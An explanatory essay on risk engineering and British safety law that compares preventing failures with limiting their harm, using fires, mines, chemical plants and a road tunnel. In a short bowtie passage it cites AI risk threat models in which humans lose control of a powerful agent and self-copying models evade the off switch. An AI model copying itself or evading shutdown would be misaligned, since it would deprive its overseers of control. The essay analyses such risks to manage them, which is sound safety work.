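# When Limiting the Harm of AI Failure Can Substitute for Preventing It

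## Preventing failures and limiting their harm

Engineers can make a dangerous system safer through prevention, which makes failures less likely, or mitigation, which reduces the harm a failure does without making it less likely. They usually want both, but sometimes prevention is very expensive or nobody knows how to do it well enough, and people start to ask whether mitigation could take its place. Developers of artificial intelligence are in roughly that position. Their methods for making an AI system behave as intended are imperfect, so it matters whether they can rely on limiting the harm from its misbehaviour instead. Other industries have faced this question for much longer.

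House fires illustrate the distinction. Damaged wiring can arc, meaning that current jumps a gap and gives off enough heat to ignite nearby wood or carpet. *Voluntary Standards*, a page from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), describes a device that detects unwanted arcing and cuts the power. An ordinary fuse or circuit breaker may not cut the power until a fire has already begun. Better wiring and arc-detecting devices are forms of prevention. A sprinkler limits the harm after a fire starts, often by putting it out or holding it in check until the fire department arrives, according to *Sprinklers in Structure Fires* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

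Sprinklers seem to be very good at limiting the harm from fires. NFPA Journal (2024), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, compared reported home fires from 2017 to 2021. Homes with sprinklers had 89 percent fewer civilian deaths per 1,000 fires than homes with no automatic extinguishing system, and the average property loss per fire was 55 percent lower. Homes with sprinklers may well differ in other ways, such as age, so sprinklers may not account for the whole difference. The injury rate was only 31 percent lower. Many of the injuries in homes with sprinklers happened in fires too small to set the sprinklers off, or to people fighting the fire in its first moments. A sprinkler may also activate too late to help someone whose clothing is already on fire, though it does more for people in the next room.

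### Likelihood, severity and the bowtie

Safety specialists distinguish hazards from risks. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause its harm, together with a measure of that harm. HSE calls this "a two-part concept", and both parts are necessary. A one-in-a-thousand chance means little until we know whether it is the chance of a bruised knee or of an explosion. The second part is severity, which people measure in deaths, money or some other stated unit.

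The number of failures and the average harm from each can change separately, even in opposite directions. Reported home fires in the United States fell from 734,000 in 1980 to 363,000 in 2018, according to NFPA's *Home Structure Fires*. But deaths per 1,000 reported home fires rose from 7.1 in 1980 to 8.9 in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries*. This may be because prevention mostly eliminated milder fires, though the totals alone aren't enough to tell.

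Engineers often show the two kinds of measure in a bowtie diagram. The failure is at the knot, with its causes on the left and its outcomes on the right. Preventive measures go between each cause and the failure, and mitigations go between the failure and its outcomes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* gives a simple example in which the failure is damage to a ship from a fire or explosion in its magazine, where it keeps ammunition. The causes include an ignition source and a build-up of heat, and the outcomes include injuries and the loss of the ship.

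In *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, a paper on how reliable safety equipment has to be, Jahanian (2025) describes a difference that the symmetrical drawing doesn't show. A preventive measure either stops the event or doesn't, but mitigation can partly succeed. A smoke vent, for example, might open fully, mostly or hardly at all. Jahanian also assumes that some loss remains even when every mitigation works, because the fire has still happened.

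Whether a measure counts as prevention or mitigation depends on which event the analyst puts at the knot. The arc detector prevents a fire, but if the knot is "wiring arcs", the detector is mitigation, because the arc has already happened. Likewise, the hoses aimed at the first tank become prevention if the knot is "fire spreads to a second fuel tank". This matters for substitution because someone who claims to have replaced prevention with mitigation may only have moved the knot to a later event, which they may still need to prevent very reliably.

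AI researchers have borrowed the diagram. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) used it in interviews with developers of AI agents (AI models that take actions through software tools rather than only producing text), who were asked to put a risk they had worked on at the centre and fill in the two sides. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sketches a bowtie whose central event is humans losing effective control over a powerful agent. Its preventive barriers include limits on computing power, and its mitigations include an internationally coordinated shutdown and "human-in-the-loop oversight". The oversight is an odd mitigation for this event, because a human in the loop may have no means of control left once humans have lost effective control.

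*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods that AI developers could take from other industries, applies the same bowtie diagram to a model that copies itself. The possible outcomes include that copies evade the off switch and that developers can't be sure they have found every copy. The review criticizes the bowtie for assuming a straight causal chain and leaving out interactions between causes, consequences and controls. That is a serious gap here because a failure can disable the controls meant to limit its harm.

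### Two ways to reach £1,000

Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and a failure costs £10 million. The expected loss is the likelihood of each possible failure multiplied by its severity, summed over all possible failures. With only one kind of failure, the expected loss is £10 million divided by 1,000, or £10,000 a year.

Now an engineer offers the owner a choice between cutting the chance of failure tenfold and cutting the damage from a failure tenfold, with the other left unchanged. Either improvement brings the expected loss down to £1,000 a year. The table also gives the expected number of failures if 1,000 such machines run independently for ten years.

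| | Yearly chance per machine | Cost of one failure | Expected loss per machine per year | Expected failures, 1,000 machines over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1 in 1,000 | £10 million | £10,000 | 10 |
| Prevention | 1 in 10,000 | £10 million | £1,000 | 1 |
| Mitigation | 1 in 1,000 | £1 million | £1,000 | 10 |

The two improvements result in the same expected loss, but few people would be indifferent between them. Mitigation leaves ten failures in the decade, compared with one under prevention. If every failure hurts somebody, then somebody still gets hurt ten times, though less badly each time. But prevention does not make the worst case any less severe. An owner who can find £1 million in a bad year but not £10 million will survive any one of the small failures and go bankrupt after the large one.

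In *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, Jackson and Kunreuther (1981) argued that when two nuclear power policies have the same expected loss, risk-averse people will choose the one with less chance of a very large loss. Large parts of the public may even prefer a policy with a higher expected loss if they think it makes a catastrophe less likely. Jackson and Kunreuther saw no analytical way to settle whose preference should count, because everyone near the reactor lives with the same risk.

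The engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, went further and called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They defined risk as the whole list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong (s), how likely it is (p), and how bad it would be (x). The list contains one triplet (s, p, x) for each scenario. Expected loss is the sum of p times x over the list, so it gives a single number and omits the probability and damage of each scenario.

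They also turned the list into a curve that gives, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The curve starts at the probability of any damage at all and ends at the greatest damage possible. Prevention lowers the curve, and mitigation shortens it. In the example, prevention gives a curve with a height of 1 in 10,000 that extends to £10 million, while mitigation gives one ten times as high that stops at £1 million. The area under each curve is the expected loss, which is £1,000 in both cases and so doesn't show the difference between them. More recent practice has kept this idea. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also describes risk by the full probability distribution of outcomes.

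Learning is the other thing missing from the tie. With prevention in place, the 1,000 machines have about a 37 percent chance of getting through the decade with no failure at all. That would be pleasant, but it would tell the owner little. Even if the true chance of failure were double the engineer's estimate, a clean decade would still come up about 14 percent of the time. Under mitigation the owner should see about ten failures, and each is a test of whether the damage really stops near £1 million. So frequent small failures make a claim about mitigation easier to check. (They only check it for the ordinary sort of failure. Ten small fires are weak evidence about a large one.)

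### What "lowering the cost of failure" can mean

People who talk about reducing the consequences of failure can mean different things. They may mean that the failure does less physical harm, as when a sprinkler keeps a fire to one room. They may mean that recovery is quicker, as when a family returns home in a week instead of a year, or a firm restores its lost files from a backup the same afternoon. They may also mean that somebody else pays for the damage.

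The harm itself shrinks only if there is less physical harm or recovery is quicker. Insuring the £10 million machine replaces the owner's small risk of ruin with a steady premium, which may be well worth having. But such machines still fail just as often and as badly, and the insurer now expects to pay out £10,000 a year. Insurance reduces the harm only to the extent that the money gets the factory rebuilt sooner. Otherwise, it just moves the loss from the owner to the insurer. Compensation can also help victims, but it cannot reverse a death.

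Standard lists of safety options separate preventing failures from limiting their harm. The international vocabulary for risk management, quoted in BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*, has separate entries for changing the likelihood, changing the consequences, and sharing the risk through contracts and financing. *Three Steps to Treating Your Organizational Risks*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, makes the same distinctions. Everyday usage is less precise. According to the same vocabulary, people use both "risk mitigation" and "risk prevention" for treatments that deal with bad consequences, so a company that announces "mitigations" may have done any of the things on the list, including buying insurance.

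### When mitigation replaces prevention

Adding a sprinkler to a well-wired house is not substitution, because the owner hasn't given up any prevention. The sprinkler only lowers the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the chosen measures are in place. Some risk always remains. British law, for instance, requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive says plainly that this does not mean zero.

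Substitution begins when someone omits or relaxes a preventive measure because the mitigation is in place. Suppose the machine's owner installs the £1 million limit and then drops the maintenance that held failures to 1 in 1,000, so that they rise to 1 in 100. If the limit always works, the expected loss is still £10,000 a year. But the owner now depends on the limit ten times as often. If it fails one time in ten, the chance of a £10 million loss returns to the original 1 in 1,000, and the owner also bears the smaller losses when the limit works.

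A good argument for accepting such a trade is that prevention requires people to think of a cause before they can block it. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic of reactor safety studies who worried about scenarios that nobody had listed. They agree that the critic had a point, and propose adding a category for everything left out and estimating its probability too. Mitigation is a more practical answer. A sprinkler works on a fire with an unforeseen cause, provided it is the kind of fire the sprinkler was built for.

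Too much confidence in prevention can also lead people to neglect mitigation. Jackson and Kunreuther described how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required an emergency cooling system to keep reactor cores from overheating and, once satisfied with it, stopped including overheating among the accidents it tested plants against. The commission was treating an unlikely accident as impossible, and nobody then had much reason to compare reactor designs by how well they would cope with an overheated core. After a serious fire at the Brown's Ferry plant in 1975, the commission ordered better fire protection but rejected the argument that the incident showed cores could overheat.

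Whether mitigation can substitute for prevention in a particular case depends on four questions. What sets the limit on harm, meaning the most damage that a failure should do if the mitigation works as intended? Does that limit depend on the thing that fails? Who bears the remaining harm? How do the answers change as the system grows?

The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, has both physical and estimated limits on harm. Its magnets store on the order of 10 billion joules. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) explains that engineers physically divided the machine into separate sectors, so this energy is not all in one source. Other limits are only estimates, and one proved wrong in September 2008. An electrical fault started an arc that wrecked equipment and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow far above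 that of the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. The error mattered for anyone who might be underground, where escaping helium can displace the oxygen. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, changed its protective measures afterwards.

Sakharov uses ATLAS, one of the collider's large detectors, to discuss dependence. ATLAS has a safety system that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls, so a fault in those controls need not disable the safety system too.

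Harm is harder to limit as a system grows, and growth is usually what its builders want. The energy in the collider's beam is the number of bunches of protons, times the protons in each bunch, times the energy of each proton. Physicists want all three to be large, but increasing any of them also increases the damage a stray beam could do. The number of machines can grow too. A loss limit of £1 million per machine is reassuring if machines fail one at a time, but if a single fault can make all 1,000 fail on the same day, the total loss could reach £1 billion.

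## Edwards v National Coal Board and the "reasonably practicable" test

British law lets an employer leave out a safety precaution if its cost is far out of proportion to the risk it would remove. This test comes from a court case about the death of a coal miner. Under it, mitigation weakens the case for also paying for prevention, because it leaves less risk for prevention to remove.

Joseph Edwards was a timberman, who put up supports in a mine. He died when part of the side of a travelling road, an underground passage that miners use to get about, fell on him. The side had a hidden defect. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an advice organisation's summary of the case, the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable"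 to avoid the breach. The mine belonged to the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. In the usual account, the Board argued that supporting all its roadways would cost too much.

The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board in 1949. More than half of the roads already had artificial support, and the Board's officials had never considered whether to support this one. The cost of supporting all the other roads did not excuse their failure to consider it.

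Lawyers still quote Lord Justice Asquith's explanation of the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A mine owner must compare the risk with the "sacrifice", in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The test therefore favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would, because the owner must take the measure even if the sacrifice slightly outweighs the risk.

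The owner also has to prove the disproportion, so Edwards's family did not need to show that supporting the road would have been worth the money. Rushton and Finch (2018) point out in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* that section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 puts the same burden on defendants in criminal cases. The owner must make the computation before the accident. Rushton and Finch, who are safety consultants, think that on a strict reading of Asquith only a defence prepared in advance will help a defendant. The timing also gives owners some protection, because a court should not treat an accident as having been likely just because it happened.

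### When the mine owner won

Five years later the House of Lords decided another case about a fatal fall in a mine, Marshall v Gotham, and this time the owner won. ICLR's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952), a law report from an earlier stage of the case, describes a gypsum mine where marl fell from the roof and killed a workman. The owner had a system of tapping the roof but did not prop it. The fall came from slickenside, an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. Regulations again required the owner to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable, and the claimant argued that the owner could have propped all the roofs.

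The UK Supreme Court later summarised Lord Reid's reasons for rejecting this. The danger was very rare. Propping would have taken considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense, and its protection would have been far from complete. It would also have given the miners a false sense of security. This last reason bears on any attempt to trade one safety measure for another, because a measure that makes people less careful protects them less than its strength alone would suggest. Lord Keith, another of the judges, doubted that comparing the risk with the sacrifice could settle such cases by itself.

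The two decisions seem compatible. The Coal Board already supported most of its roads and had not thought about this one. In the gypsum mine, the hazard was rare, nobody could detect it in advance, and props were a poor remedy for it.

The House of Lords' 1950 decision in Paris v Stepney Borough Council shows how severity affects the duty more clearly than either mining case, since both of those concerned falling rock, which kills people. Paris worked in the council's garage, and the council knew he had only one good eye. While he was hammering at a rusty bolt, a chip of metal flew into that eye and blinded him. Employers did not normally supply goggles for this kind of work. Paris was no more likely to be hit than a colleague with two good eyes, but the same injury would have left the colleague able to see. The majority held that the council had to take this difference into account in deciding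 whether to give him goggles, so severity alone could raise the duty.

Paris was a negligence case about the general duty to take reasonable care, but severity also matters under the "reasonably practicable" test. According to Old Square Chambers' *Baker v. Quantum* (2009), a note on a case that one of its barristers had just won, the Court of Appeal held that year that Asquith's "quantum of risk" covers the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood. The Supreme Court overturned that decision two years later, but Lord Mance, in the majority, still listed the gravity of the risk among the things to weigh. If greater severity can raise the duty, reducing the severity can presumably lower it, which would give mitigation a way to replace prevention in law.

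### Does the disproportion have to be "gross"?

That 2009 case, Baker v Quantum Clothing, also raised some doubt about the word "gross". Mrs Baker had worked in a knitting factory with noise at about 86 decibels, and her hearing had suffered. A 1972 government code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels but warned that staying within it might not remove all risk. Ear protection was cheap, and the trial judge found that no reasonable employer could have used cost or difficulty as an excuse for not offering it.

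She lost anyway, by three votes to two in the UK Supreme Court in 2011. The majority held that "safe" meant safe by the standards of the time, which the code had set, so the judges didn't need to decide what was reasonably practicable. (Nine judges heard the case at its various stages and five of them would have found for her, as O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, a lawyer's commentary, points out.)

Lord Mance nevertheless criticised the Court of Appeal for requiring "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer could refuse a precaution. He called this "an unjustified gloss" on the statutory words "reasonably practicable". O'Leary reads the majority as holding that the disproportion need not be gross.

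That reading is probably too strong. Lord Dyson expressly adopted the two paragraphs before Lord Mance's criticism, but not the criticism, and he accepted that Edwards was the classic statement of the test. Lord Saville agreed with both of them in two sentences that didn't mention the point. Lord Kerr, who dissented, said that the disproportion must be gross. So only Lord Mance clearly rejected the requirement, and the decision did not depend on his remark. HSE, which enforces the law, still applies the requirement.

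O'Leary also complains about the incentives the ruling creates. Two of the employers in the litigation had looked into the risks below 90 decibels and understood them better than most. The court held them liable from 1985, while the average employer was not liable until 1990. An employer can't weigh a risk it doesn't know about, and under this ruling it may benefit from not finding out.

### How HSE does the computation

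HSE divides risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained that the operator has to reduce it almost regardless of cost. A risk in the bottom band is "broadly acceptable", and following good practice is normally enough. People will tolerate a risk in the middle band for the sake of the benefits, provided the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's main policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), puts the top of the middle band at a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The bottom is about 1 in a million for both.

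Most cases don't require a calculation of cost against risk. Inspectors start with good practice, the precautions HSE already recognises as satisfying the law in that kind of situation. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, instructions for inspectors of hazardous sites, describes this as the minimum standard. An operator cannot use a calculation to justify doing less. If good practice doesn't cover the whole problem, which is common with new technology or unusual plants, the operator must look for further measures and adopt them unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

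HSE compares the two sides by converting deaths into money. It divides the cost of a measure by the number of deaths the measure should prevent, then divides the result by the value of preventing one death, which it takes to be about £1 million. An alarm that costs £600,000 and should prevent 0.2 deaths over its lifetime costs £3 million per death prevented, so its disproportion factor is 3. HSE deducts any savings to the operator, such as less damage to its own equipment, from the cost. If the measure shifts risk onto someone else, HSE subtracts that from the benefit. For example, storing a chemical in drums instead of one large tank is safer for the neighbours but more dangerous for the workers who have to change the drums.

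An operator must take any measure with a factor of 1 or less. Near the bottom of the middle band, it may be able to refuse a measure once the factor is above 1 or perhaps 2. At the top of the band, it can refuse only if the factor is at least 10. HSE leaves everything in between to professional judgement. These numbers go back at least to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 there for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high.

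Operators might reasonably object that nobody has told them what "gross" means. A company can do all the analysis, calculate a factor of 5, and still not know whether it is breaking the law. HSE acknowledges in its principles that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider, and that it has no formula of its own for when a disproportion becomes gross. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE wrote that an upper limit of 10 "has been suggested", but that it was unclear how the factor should rise with the risk.

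HSE replies that inspectors have to judge each case separately, and that the disproportion can be larger where the risk is larger. It also thinks the flexibility is useful, arguing that setting goals and letting companies choose how to meet them supports innovation. Some cases are easy. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, and spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. HSE's defence of leaving the term open is fair, since a single number would probably be wrong for many plants. But it helps less with harder cases, which can easily arise when a company argues for relying on mitigation.

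### The duty to do both

For sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, British law explicitly requires both prevention and mitigation. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 workers and destroyed the plant. A committee of experts then recommended a strategy of identifying hazardous sites, controlling them to prevent major accidents, and limiting the effects of any accidents that still happened. According to Rushton and Finch, this strategy greatly influenced the European rules that followed.

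The current British version is the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, or COMAH. Regulation 5 requires every operator to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to limit their consequences for people and the environment. An operator therefore can't meet its duty to prevent major accidents just by having an emergency plan.

However, HSE interprets "all measures necessary" to mean the same as ALARP. The operator has to consider both prevention and mitigation, but it may reject a particular measure as grossly disproportionate. So the duty to do both doesn't determine how much prevention the operator needs once it has good mitigation.

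### The ordering problem

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people. At £1 million a life, the expected loss is £10,000 a year, or £300,000 over the plant's 30-year life. (This ignores discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later years. At the 1.5 percent that HSE effectively uses for safety benefits, the total would be about £240,000, which doesn't change the argument.)

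A preventive measure costs £200,000 and would make the accident 90 percent less likely. It saves £270,000, which is more than it costs, so the operator has to adopt it.

But suppose the operator first installs a mitigation, such as a blast wall, so that the accident would kill one person instead of ten. The expected loss falls to £30,000. The preventive measure still costs £200,000 and still makes the accident 90 percent less likely, but it now reduces the expected loss by only £27,000. The cost is 7.4 times the benefit, so the operator can argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

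If the mitigation costs £100,000, an operator who started with prevention could use the same argument against the mitigation.

| Measure | Cost | Expected loss remaining | Saving | Cost divided by saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention alone | £200,000 | £30,000 | £270,000 | 0.74 |
| Mitigation alone | £100,000 | £30,000 | £270,000 | 0.37 |
| Both, considered together | £300,000 | £3,000 | £297,000 | 1.01 |
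| Prevention, added after mitigation | £200,000 | £3,000 | £27,000 | 7.4 |
| Mitigation, added after prevention | £100,000 | £3,000 | £27,000 | 3.7 |

The last three rows describe the same final plant, which has both measures, costs £300,000 to protect, and has a remaining expected loss of £3,000. Yet the law might require all of that protection or only half of it, depending on which measure the operator happened to assess first.

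Three of HSE's rules for hazardous sites bear on this. The first requires an operator with several options to implement all those that are reasonably practicable, singly or in combination. The combination here has a factor of 1.01. Because the estimates are so uncertain, HSE doesn't regard even a factor of 2 as clearly different from 1, so the operator should have to install both.

HSE also requires operators to compare all options against the same baseline. If that baseline is the plant with neither measure, prevention has a factor of 0.74 and passes. The operator can't include the blast wall in the baseline when assessing prevention but leave it out when assessing the blast wall itself.

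Finally, inspectors may not accept a less protective option because it is significantly cheaper. This rules out mitigation alone if the alternative is both measures, since both together leave a tenth of the expected loss under mitigation alone. The rule doesn't help in choosing between mitigation alone and prevention alone, because each leaves an expected loss of £30,000. By that measure neither is less protective, even though mitigation leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death and prevention leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of ten.

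Together, these rules seem to block the manoeuvre when the operator is considering both measures at once, as when designing a new plant. They are weaker when the mitigation is already in place. If the operator built the blast wall five years ago and someone proposes the preventive measure now, the obvious baseline is the plant with the wall. HSE requires "the same baseline case" for every option but doesn't specify which existing measures it should include.

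The operator would also have a decent argument. Prevention and mitigation each save £270,000 when measured from the unprotected plant, but they can't both get full credit, because that would total £540,000 and the whole risk was only worth £300,000. The extra £200,000 buys a reduction of 0.027 expected deaths, and the money could very likely save more lives elsewhere. HSE warns its staff against demanding more and more barriers in a "belt and braces" approach, and tells them they can require a barrier only if the cost of introducing it isn't grossly disproportionate.

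If the mitigation works, leaving out the prevention may be the right decision, since it would be strange for the law to ignore a safeguard already in place. The danger is that the operator chooses which measure to assess first and also supplies the estimates.

HSE does not let operators use cost-benefit analysis to undermine good practice, so the calculation doesn't matter if the preventive measure is already recognised as good practice. An operator that already has the measure also can't easily remove it after building the wall, because HSE allows operators to relax existing controls only in exceptional circumstances, such as new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or a significant fall in the number of people at risk. The manoeuvre therefore works best for new preventive measures that haven't yet become standard, which are also the ones regulators know least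 about.

### How firm is a factor of 7.4?

Whether 7.4 counts as gross depends on who is in danger. If the ten people are workers who are always on site, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year without protection. That is at the top of the middle band, where the factor has to be at least 10. With the mitigation, and assuming each worker is equally likely to be the one who dies, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, well inside the band. Under the Sizewell figure of 3 for workers, the operator could then refuse the preventive measure.

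But if the ten people are neighbours, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is still the most HSE will tolerate. The factor then has to be at least 10, so at 7.4 the operator still has to pay for prevention. Mitigation thus helps the operator by reducing the benefit of further prevention, and it can also move the plant down the band, to where HSE requires less spending for each pound of benefit.

The calculation also assumes that the mitigation always works. If it fails one time in ten, and all ten people die when it does, the average accident kills 1.9 people. Prevention then saves about £51,000 and the factor drops to 3.9. If the mitigation fails half the time, the factor is about 1.3, and HSE would almost certainly require the prevention. An operator that wants to rely on mitigation therefore needs good evidence of how often it fails, which the engineering standards for safety equipment are meant to provide.

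The likelihood of the accident is even less certain. HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance is 1 in 100 a year, prevention saves £270,000 even with the mitigation in place, and the factor is 0.74 again. HSE expects operators to check whether their conclusion holds under different assumptions, particularly when they are trying to show that a measure isn't worthwhile, and the conclusion here does not hold. Where the uncertainty is large, or the worst case would affect many people, HSE tells operators to be cautious and implement any measure that looks reasonable on its face.

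The argument could also fail if the site expands until the same accident would kill ten people even with the blast wall. Prevention would then save £270,000 again, and the operator should install the preventive measure. HSE requires operators to keep reviewing risks as circumstances change, but it also accepts that adding a measure to an old plant may not be reasonably practicable even when a new plant would need it. If adding the measure now costs £2 million, because the operator has to shut the plant and rebuild part of it, the factor is back to 7.4. The law might therefore never clearly require prevention from a company that chose mitigation when it was small, although it would have done so if the company had built the larger plant from scratch.

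### Eliminating the risk first

Australian law addresses part of this problem by setting the order in which a business must consider its options and their cost. Under the model Work Health and Safety Act, which most Australian jurisdictions have adopted, a business must eliminate risks to health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable. It may minimise them instead only if eliminating them isn't reasonably practicable. The business must assess the extent of the risk and the available ways of eliminating or minimising it before considering the cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

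Suppose the plant could spend £200,000 to switch to a process that can't explode. An Australian operator would have to consider this first, when the switch was still worth the full £300,000, and would have to make the switch. It couldn't build the blast wall and then argue that the switch was worth only £30,000. British law has a weaker version of the same idea. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 list avoiding risks as the first of their general principles of prevention, ahead of evaluating the risks that an employer can't avoid.

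The Australian order doesn't always put prevention before mitigation, though, because a measure can make an accident less likely without eliminating the risk. The original preventive measure made the explosion 90 percent less likely but didn't eliminate the risk, so it only minimised it, as the blast wall does. Both belong to the second step, where the Act doesn't give prevention priority over mitigation. Australian regulations do rank the ways of minimising a risk, and prefer substitution, isolation and engineering to training or protective equipment. But a blast wall and an automatic shut-off valve could both count as engineering, so an operator choosing between them would still have to decide which to assess first.

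## A road tunnel fire and the engineering standards for limiting harm

When a vehicle catches fire in a road tunnel, the smoke can suffocate people far from the flames. Tunnel operators therefore install equipment to put the fire out, extract the smoke and guide people to the exits. This equipment is mitigation, because it doesn't make a fire less likely.

Jahanian, a safety engineer in Sydney, used a 6-kilometre twin tunnel to work out how reliable such equipment has to be. The tunnel has 0.7 fires a year, and its operator will tolerate a fatal fire no more than once in 1,000 years. So out of about 700 fires in that time, at most one may kill anybody. (The figures are realistic, but Jahanian changed them to protect confidential project information.)

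### Safety functions and integrity levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must act correctly when something dangerous happens. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Engineers who follow it divide the protection of a plant or tunnel into safety functions, which are specific actions that a system must perform to keep risk tolerable, such as extracting smoke when a detector senses a fire.

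Each function has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when it's needed. IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

A higher level usually requires hardware that fails less often and stricter engineering and maintenance, so setting the level higher than necessary wastes money. A level that is too low leaves people in danger. The table applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year. For functions that have to act more often, the standard uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

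### Multiplying the safeguards

Many engineers use layer of protection analysis to decide which level a function needs. Chemical companies developed the method in the 1990s, and engineers have probably done several million of these analyses since. The analyst picks one starting fault and one bad outcome, estimates how often the fault happens, and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand.

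Suppose the cooling on a chemical reactor fails once every ten years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to restore cooling 1 time in 10, and the pressure relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The reactor then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company will tolerate a burst only once in 100,000 years, it needs another safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 10.

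The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't make another's more likely and that the original fault doesn't disable any of them. If the alarm and an automatic shut-off both use the same temperature sensor, a broken sensor disables both. William Bridges and Art Dowell, two of the method's originators, say that analysts can't use the method when the safeguards aren't independent. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes organisations that counted one safety system as two because it had two sensors and two valves, even though it had only one controller. This lowered the calculated risk, although a fault in the controller could still disable the whole system.

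Analysts can also overlook equipment that a safeguard depends on. Several companies found that their relief valves failed to open between 0.1 and 2 percent of the time. But about 1 to 4 percent of the time, workers had accidentally left closed a shut-off valve next to the relief valve, which kept the relief valve from releasing pressure. This happened even when the shut-off valve had a tag saying it was sealed open. A committee writing industry guidance therefore told plants with such shut-off valves to assume that the relief valve fails 1 time in 10, until they had audited the problem or installed something better.

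### Why mitigation gets less credit

Layer of protection analysis works best for prevention because a preventive safeguard leaves only one harmful outcome to analyze. If a relief valve works, for example, the reactor doesn't burst, so the only harmful outcome is a burst when the valve fails. With mitigation there are two harmful outcomes to analyze, a smaller harm if the safeguard works and the full harm if it doesn't.

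Suppose the machine whose failure costs £10 million has a safeguard that cuts the loss to £1 million but fails 1 time in 20. The average failure then costs 0.95 × £1 million + 0.05 × £10 million = £1.45 million, and more than a third of that comes from the cases in which the safeguard fails. An equally reliable preventive safeguard would bring the average down to £0.5 million, because there would be no loss in the 19 cases in 20 when it worked.

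So a limit on harm is also a claim about likelihood. An owner who says that a failure costs at most £1 million means that it costs £1 million 19 times out of 20. With 1,000 machines and ten failures in a decade, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one failure costs the full £10 million. With 10,000 machines and 100 failures, the owner should expect about five such losses. The safeguard on each machine is as good as before, but the owner can no longer plan as if the limit always holds.

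Making the safeguard more reliable lowers the average, but not below £1 million. To keep the average below £1.1 million, the safeguard can fail no more than about 1 time in 90.

### Ten parts and 1,024 combinations

The tunnel is more complicated than the machine because it has five safety functions, and they share equipment.

| Safety function | Parts it needs |
|---|---|
| Automatic fire suppression | Heat detector, fire detection panel, deluge system |
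| Manual fire suppression | Fire detection panel, cameras, plant control system, operator, operator's software, deluge system |
| Automatic smoke extraction | Heat detector, fire detection panel, plant control system, ventilation |
| Manual smoke extraction | Plant control system, operator, operator's software, ventilation |
| Evacuation | Plant control system, operator, operator's software, exit lights and signs, people in the tunnel |

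Jahanian treats each of the ten parts as either working or not, so the tunnel can be in any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states when a fire starts. A spreadsheet can go through all of them. For each state, the analyst multiplies the probabilities for the ten parts, works out from the table which functions still work, and uses simple rules to determine how bad the fire will be. For example, if smoke extraction and evacuation both fail, people may die. If people get out but fire suppression fails, the fire only damages equipment. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of all the states that lead to each outcome and multiplies each total by 0.7 fires a year to get the outcome's yearly frequency.

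The calculation multiplies the failure chances of parts rather than functions, so it avoids the problem of shared equipment. It assumes, quite pessimistically, that the operator fails 1 time in 10 and that the tunnel's users fail to evacuate properly 1 time in 5.

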